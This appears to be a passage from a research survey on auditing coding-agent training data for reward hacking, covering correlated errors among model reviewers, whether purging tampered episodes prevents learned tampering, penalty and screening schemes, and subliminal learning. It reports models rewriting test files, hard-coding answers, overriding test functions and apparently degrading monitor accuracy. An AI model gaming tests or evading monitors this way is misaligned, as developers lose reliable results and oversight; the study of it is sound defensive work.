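Good seeds are hard to find. Earlier audits supply only cases that somebody caught. Public collections cover more kinds of tampering, but their trajectories may look different from the developer's own. For example, the conversations in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* have 14 to 49 messages and would stand out in a log of much longer episodes. The developer can also produce seeds in its own environments by telling an agent to tamper, but an agent following instructions may tamper differently from one that discovered the trick in training.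 Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by building biases into the reward and letting training produce the hacks.

### What a second reviewer adds

If a second reviewer with 85% recall makes errors independently of the first, the second misses 15% of the 1,500 tampered trajectories that the first one missed, leaving 225. If the two miss the same cases, all 1,500 remain.

Measured correlations between model judges lie between these extremes. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors say nothing about another's, and 1 means that the judges err on exactly the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. They used five open-weight models with two prompts each, which made ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21. For n judges with average correlation ρ, they calculate the equivalent number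 of independent judges as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

which is about 3.5 for these ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Many items were ambiguous, and "wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, but the differences in difficulty that Kohli could measure explained little of the pattern.

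Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. On coding trajectories, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 20.6%, which they take as a sign that each model has its own weaknesses. However, each model was wrong only about 13% of the time. If the overlap is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by about 7%, and 20.6% would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.24, similar to that of Hossain and colleagues' open-weight judges.

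None of these studies measured how often reviewers miss the same tampering. If their correlations did apply to missed tampering, the million-trajectory example would come out like this:

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Tampered trajectories both miss | Misses that capture–recapture would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 225 |
| 0.21 | 493 | 135 |
| 0.39 | 722 | 78 |
| 0.56 | 939 | 40 |
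| 1 | 1,500 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, both reviewers miss more tampering, but their lists also overlap more, so capture–recapture makes the audit look better. At a correlation of 0.56, it would estimate 40 misses when there were 939.

If a second reviewer's false alarms are independent of the first's, dropping everything it flags would remove another 47,000 honest trajectories and at most 1,275 more tampered ones.

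### Reviewers that resemble the original grader

A reviewer built from the same model as the original grader will tend to accept tampered trajectories for the same reasons the grader did, so adding it may leave nearly all of the 1,500 in place.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models and found that their errors were more alike when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

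Experiments also suggest that models are worse at catching errors in their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when the checker came from a different family. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six small models questions about medical images. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself. When the answer was hidden and the model solved the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. An auditor who runs the grader's model again with a fresh prompt should expect it to repeat its errors in a similar way. Taking several votes from one model doesn't fix this either, since Peng and colleagues found little further gain after three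 to five votes.

A different model can still repeat the grader's mistakes if it follows the same specification. Suppose the specification passes any run that ends with a success status, and 1,200 of the 1,500 missed trajectories got their reward by exiting early with that status. A second reviewer that applies this rule will accept all 1,200. Even if it catches 85% of the other 300, 1,245 will remain undetected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of judge that applied the same scoring criteria. Possible explanations include overly literal readings of the criteria and unwritten conventions, but the data couldn't separate these from similarities in training.

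A weaker reviewer can be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and open-weight ones. At that correlation, a second reviewer with 60% recall would leave about 720 tampered trajectories, compared with 939 for a reviewer with 85% recall and a correlation of 0.56. A check that uses different evidence, such as a clean re-run or a comparison of file hashes, may be even more independent.

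Seeded cases let the auditor measure the correlation between reviewers' errors instead of guessing it. If two reviewers each miss 45 of 300 seeds, both would miss about 7 of the same seeds if their errors were independent, and all 45 if their errors were identical. If both missed 28 of the same seeds, the correlation would be about 0.56 for the kinds of tampering in the seeds.

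## Does removing tampered data stop a model from learning to tamper?

Removing tampered data can stop a model from learning to tamper. In the clearest experiment, this kept tampering near zero in a model that otherwise tampered on most problems. But a model can still discover tampering if later training leaves the loophole open. Training on honest answers can also make a model more likely to cheat if the model that wrote them had been told to cheat.

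### Training on o4-mini's accepted attempts

The best evidence for purging comes from the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues. They fine-tuned small open models on the 15,599 attempts by o4-mini that had passed the tests. About 1.2% of these attempts were false passes. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, which still let the models edit the tests.

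For comparison, the researchers first ran the reinforcement learning on eight models without any fine-tuning. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper without any bad examples. The other six got better at arithmetic.

Fine-tuning on o4-mini's attempts made some of those six models tamper much more during later reinforcement learning. Immediately after fine-tuning, they almost never tampered, so a test at that point would have found nothing wrong. During reinforcement learning, the tampering rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely output. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same training, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

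Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training made some models resistant, but they didn't test this. EleutherAI also found differences between model families. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models hacked more on exploits they had never seen. Qwen 3 models improved significantly on unseen exploits only when explicitly asked to hack. Even if one model trains on a dataset without learning to tamper, a developer can't assume the dataset is safe for another model.

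The bad examples may also have influenced how the models tampered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote test.py, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered tampering through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number in solution.py instead. These are different models, though, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

The model also cheated on other tasks, but in a different way. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model mostly hard-coded answers, so a developer who checked only for edited test files would miss most of the cheating.

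Khalifa and colleagues removed every false pass, only about 190 examples, from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Tampering stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried.

This is a strong result, but it comes from one model, which hadn't tampered when it went straight to reinforcement learning. The purge removed the bad examples that had apparently started the tampering. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B found the loophole without any bad examples, so the same purge might not have stopped it. The researchers could also identify every false pass exactly, which an auditor of real coding data can't do.

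### How much contamination is enough?

To find out whether the resistant models had simply seen too few bad examples, Khalifa and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 attempts in which 5%, 10% or 20% were tampered. They swapped honest attempts for tampered ones, so the size of the set and the amount of training stayed the same. These are the approximate tampering rates that three small models reached during reinforcement learning:

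| Model | 5% tampered | 10% or 20% tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, tampering rose more slowly with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about the same rate with all three sets, so in that model a lower share of tampering in the data only delayed the increase.

The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B tampered less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 bad examples among 15,599 (1.2%), but about 80% of the time after training on 100 among 2,000 (5%). The larger set also contained far more honest examples, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, an auditor who discards a lot of honest data to remove a few more tampered episodes could end up with a more harmful dataset.

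Fine-tuning on mostly honest examples may even have made Qwen2.5-3B less likely to tamper. It tampered about 60% of the time when it went straight to reinforcement learning, but only 19% when it was first fine-tuned on the set that was 5% tampered. The other 95% of that set demonstrated how to solve the problems, which probably made tampering less useful.

These results are discouraging for partial purges of heavily contaminated data. In the earlier example, a check with 80% recall cut the tampered share of a dataset from 33% to about 9.5%, which is close to a level that produced a lot of tampering in all three models. The same check would cut o4-mini's 1.2% to about 0.25%. Khalifa and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 1.2%, so their experiments don't show whether 0.25% is low enough.

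### Three ways to treat a tampered attempt

A developer can also deal with tampered attempts during reinforcement learning, rather than only purging the data before fine-tuning. Screening leaves these attempts out of the update. Relabelling keeps them but gives them the true reward, as Xiaomi did with the confirmed hacks in *MiMo-V2.6*. A penalty subtracts a chosen amount from their reward, which may leave it above or below the true one. Of the three, only screening helps when the model is learning by imitation.

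Khalifa and colleagues' experiments and those described below both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which calculates each attempt's advantage relative to its group with the formula given earlier. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two solve it honestly, two tamper with the tests, and four fail. An accepted attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0.

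| Treatment | Reward for tampering | Advantage of tampered attempts | Advantage of honest passes | Advantage of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Screening | Left out | None | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Relabelling | 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 |

If tampered attempts are left untreated, training reinforces tampering as strongly as it reinforces solving the problem. Screening them out stops this reinforcement but doesn't discourage tampering. Relabelling them discourages tampering as much as training discourages ordinary failures. The penalty of 0.5 is too small to discourage tampering, because a tampered attempt still scores above the group's average of 0.375, so training makes tampering more likely.

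The results are different on a problem that the model can't solve. Suppose two attempts tamper and the other six fail:

| Treatment | Advantage of tampered attempts | Advantage of failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Screening | None | 0.00 |
| Relabelling | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

The penalty of 0.5 now has no effect, because it halves both the reward for tampering and the standard deviation, so the advantage stays the same. Relabelling gives every attempt the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. Only the large penalty discourages tampering here, and it does so by making honest failures more likely.

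Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after it had trained on the contaminated data. All three brought tampering below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The true reward also recovered and kept improving. The penalties probably worked because the model could solve many of the problems, so honest passes often competed with the tampered ones. On problems it could never solve, none of the three penalties would have changed the advantage of tampering.

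Penalties also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training environment. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. Telling the model not to edit the tests reduced tampering even faster, but it made the model worse at arithmetic. With the stricter of two warnings, the true reward fell to zero.

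The paper describes full relabelling, a penalty of 1, as a limit, but the researchers didn't run it. Another group's experiments provide that comparison.

### What perfect detection achieves

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that run_tests() would evaluate the code. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. Nobody told the model this, and before training it tried to replace the function in about 0.1% of answers.

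The model found the loophole within about 80–100 training steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers on test problems passed only its own version of the tests. Another 14% were correct but replaced the test function anyway. The evaluation used different names for the function to check that the model hadn't just memorised one name.

The researchers then tried screening and what they call a penalty, first with a monitor that recognised every false pass. A correct answer earned 3 points, the right format earned 0.5, and the penalty subtracted 3. A detected false pass therefore scored 0.5, the same as a wrong answer in the right format, so their penalty amounts to relabelling the false pass as a wrong answer.

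The model hacked about 0% of the time with the penalty and 0.9% of the time with screening. With screening, the rate also rose slowly during training, which surprised Wong and colleagues because no false pass had contributed to an update.

The likely explanation is that the monitor left some tampered answers in the data. It flagged an answer only if the code failed the real tests, so an answer that replaced the test function but also solved the problem earned full reward. These answers became more common during screening, and some later answers replaced the tests without solving the problem. The penalty gave false passes a negative advantage whenever an honest answer did better, which seems to have discouraged replacing the tests in general.

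A developer purging stored data should therefore look for the act of tampering as well as the false reward.

Under both treatments, models trained with the perfect monitor unexpectedly solved more problems than a model trained in an environment with no loophole. Wong and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for this.

### What happens when the detector makes mistakes

Real monitors miss some hacks and flag some honest work. Wong and colleagues simulated these errors by flipping some of the perfect monitor's labels. They also tested two real monitors: a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the problem and the answer. They ran each combination three times.

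With the simulated monitor at 90% accuracy, one of the three penalty runs broke out into hacking, and the hacking rate averaged 15% across the three. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet none of its penalty runs broke out, though one of its screening runs did. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking that the true labels don't cover.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half of the time during training. It caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks but also flagged much honest work. Using it for penalties still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. These counts are small, and most runs either avoided hacking or hacked heavily, so a single run would be unreliable evidence.

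False alarms made the models worse at coding. Under both screening and penalties, less accurate monitors led to lower coding performance, and the runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a significant amount. At the same monitor accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance than penalties did. Screening out an honest answer only removes it from training, whereas penalising it teaches the model to avoid good code.

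Screening is riskier than relabelling when the monitor misses hacks. Suppose four of eight attempts at an unsolvable problem involve tampering, and the monitor catches three. Screening leaves one successful hack and four failures, which gives the hack an advantage of +2.00. Relabelling gives the missed hack +2.65 and each of the three caught hacks −0.38, for a total of about +1.51 across the four. Relabelling therefore still encourages tampering, but less than screening does.

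This became extreme in one run with the probe. The probe screened out more than half of the attempts, leaving fewer honest ones to outweigh the hacks it missed, and those hacks came to dominate the updates.

Penalties can also be too small for the monitor's recall. Let C be the reward for a correct answer, P the penalty and R the monitor's recall. Compared with an honest failure, a hack gains C and loses P whenever the monitor catches it, so its average gain is

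C − RP

Hacking earns less on average than an honest failure only when the penalty P is greater than C/R. In the experiment, C was 3 and the simulated monitor caught 90% of hacks (R = 0.9), so P had to exceed 3.33. The researchers had set it at 3, so hacks earned an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.80, compared with 0.50 for an honest failure.

They calculate that a penalty of 4 would have reduced the average reward for hacking to −0.10. But a correct answer that the monitor wrongly flagged would then score −0.5, which is worse than a failure. At 60% recall, the penalty would have to exceed 5, and false alarms would do even more damage.

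The model may also learn to fool the monitor. In runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the course of training. In one run, the answers grew much longer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate on long answers. The researchers are cautious about calling this evasion because it happened in so few runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also warns that training against a monitor could lead to evasion, and says that understanding of how to use monitors in training is limited.

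A one-off purge avoids this problem because stored episodes can't change in response to the auditor's detector. The problem returns if the developer trains on the cleaned data, collects new episodes from the resulting model, and cleans those with the same detector.

### Honest answers that increased hacking

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) presents the hardest case for purging. Each coding problem in the experiment came with several tests, one of which expected the wrong answer. To pass every test, a model had to add a special case for the faulty one. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the model doesn't change the tests, but the experiment shows what can remain in data after a purge.

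The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to make sure it passed the tests, even if that meant special-casing. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, chose one without a hack where they could, and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.

They then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o-mini on these examples. For one copy, they kept the prompt that encouraged hacking. For the other, they deleted it, leaving only the problem, the reasoning and the honest answer. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind.

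Training with the original prompt reduced hacking, as one would expect from a dataset of honest answers. But training without it increased hacking significantly, by nearly as much as ordinary training on only hacks did.

The reasoning in the examples may explain this result. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32% said they intended to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one response, the model considered returning the first of three numbers to satisfy a faulty test, then wrote a function that correctly returned the largest. With the prompt removed, fine-tuning on these responses taught the model to think about the tests without being asked to, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts.

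The same 146 examples had different effects on other models. Training without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before the training. The honest answers may have had more influence on those two because they already tended to reason about passing the tests. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

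A later post, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reports that misbehaviour falls if the training prompt is more permissive than the one that produced the answers. It also reports that misbehaviour rises sharply if the developer encourages it while generating the answers and then removes that encouragement for training.

This could easily happen with stored data. Developers sometimes tell agents to look for exploits in an environment, and an auditor may tell agents to tamper to produce test cases for a detector. Some of those agents will solve the task honestly. If a pipeline strips the instructions and keeps the honest runs, it recreates the experiment. The developer could avoid this by recording the full prompt for each episode and excluding every episode whose prompt encouraged cheating, even if the agent behaved honestly.

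### Objections to the experiment

Readers asked whether the dataset was free of hacks, since a language model judge had done most of the checking. Azarbal replied that 146 examples were few enough to inspect many by hand, and that she had found and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. She had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked between an honest solution and a special-cased one, so telling them apart didn't require a judge. Missed hacks could still have contributed to the result, but the multiple-choice version makes them unlikely to explain all of it.

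"Perfect" also refers only to the absence of hacks; the filter didn't guarantee correct answers. One of the ten randomly chosen responses in the post has an ordinary bug. It is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 4 for a list that is already sorted (0, 0, 1, 1).

The comparison with training on 100% hacks may also be unfair. That training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model may have learned to hack only when told to. Training on hacks without the prompt would be a fairer comparison, and it produced the most hacking of all. This weakens the claim that honest answers were nearly as harmful as hacks, but it doesn't affect the increase in hacking over the original GPT-4o-mini.

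A third reader suspected that the filter had removed the problems where hacking came naturally. The remaining examples might then show the model as much hacking as their problems allowed, which was only talk about hacking. Azarbal answered that many problems with high hacking rates had stayed in the data because the filter chose from ten attempts. Filtering still creates a difference between training, where no answer contains a hack, and testing, where the model can hack.

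The most important unanswered question is how much of the effect would remain if the auditor also removed the suggestive reasoning. Several readers proposed testing this by training on the code alone, and Azarbal agreed that this would be very informative. She predicted that halving the number of responses that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

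The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not the cause of hacking in today's leading models. They ran the experiment only on one coding task and its multiple-choice version.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

Azarbal and colleagues also considered whether the examples had passed on something less visible than the reasoning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed every list that didn't match a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals.

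The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a hidden message that any reader could decode. A short calculation shows why sharing a starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. If J describes how the model's outputs change with its weights, the teacher's outputs shift by about JΔ. A small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's then changes the student's weights by

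αJᵀJΔ

where α is a positive step size. To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher, one multiplies the two changes together:

Δ · (αJᵀJΔ) = α‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different. The calculation covers only one small step, but Cloud and colleagues' experiments show that the effect can survive ordinary fine-tuning.

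Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later reproduced the effect in open models, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). They traced most of it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. They also found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Paraphrasing might therefore help clean a dataset, but it would also make the episodes harder to trace to their source.

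Subliminal learning can't fully explain Azarbal and colleagues' result, because examples from GPT-4o-mini also affected other models. It may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini itself, where the increase was largest.

The owl experiments don't show that a tendency to tamper can pass through honest coding episodes in this way. But developers often train a new version of a model on episodes from an older version with the same base, and subliminal learning works best when the two models share a base. If the older version tampered often, its honest episodes are riskier to train on than similar ones from an unrelated model. A detector that checks episodes one at a time is unlikely to detect the difference.

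### Why removal worked in some experiments

The experiments differ in what the filter left behind and in who had produced it.

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | What stayed in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, clean fine-tuning | All false passes | Solutions from o4-mini, which nobody had told to cheat | Tampering near zero |
| Wong and colleagues, perfect screening | All false passes | Correct solutions that also replaced the tests | 0.9% hacking, rising slowly |
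| Azarbal and colleagues, prompt deleted | All special-cased answers | Reasoning written under a prompt that encouraged hacking | More hacking in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, less in the GPT-4.1 models |
| Cloud and colleagues, same base model | Everything except plain lists of numbers | No visible sign of the trait | Trait passed on |

The successful purge had three advantages. o4-mini cheated only occasionally, apparently when it was stuck, so most of its honest solutions probably contained little thought of cheating. It also came from a different model family than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which makes subliminal learning unlikely. The model in training could solve most of the problems, so it had less to gain from tampering even though the loophole stayed open.

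In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, the prompt had influenced every example, including the honest ones. Filtering out the hacks removed the worst results but left the prompt's effect on the reasoning in the remaining examples. Wong and colleagues' screening had a milder version of the same problem, because correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the updates.

No experiment changes only one of these factors, so their relative importance is uncertain. A useful test would repeat Khalifa and colleagues' clean fine-tuning with honest solutions from a model that tampers often. If tampering stayed near zero, removing the false passes would be enough even when the data comes from such a model. If it rose, repeating the test without the written reasoning, and then with a different base model, would help show how the tampering spread.

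A developer can run a simpler version of this test on a cleaned dataset by fine-tuning a small model on it, then training that model with reinforcement learning in an isolated environment with a known loophole. Testing the model only after fine-tuning could miss the problem, because the models that later tampered on most of Khalifa and colleagues' problems had almost never done so right after fine-tuning.
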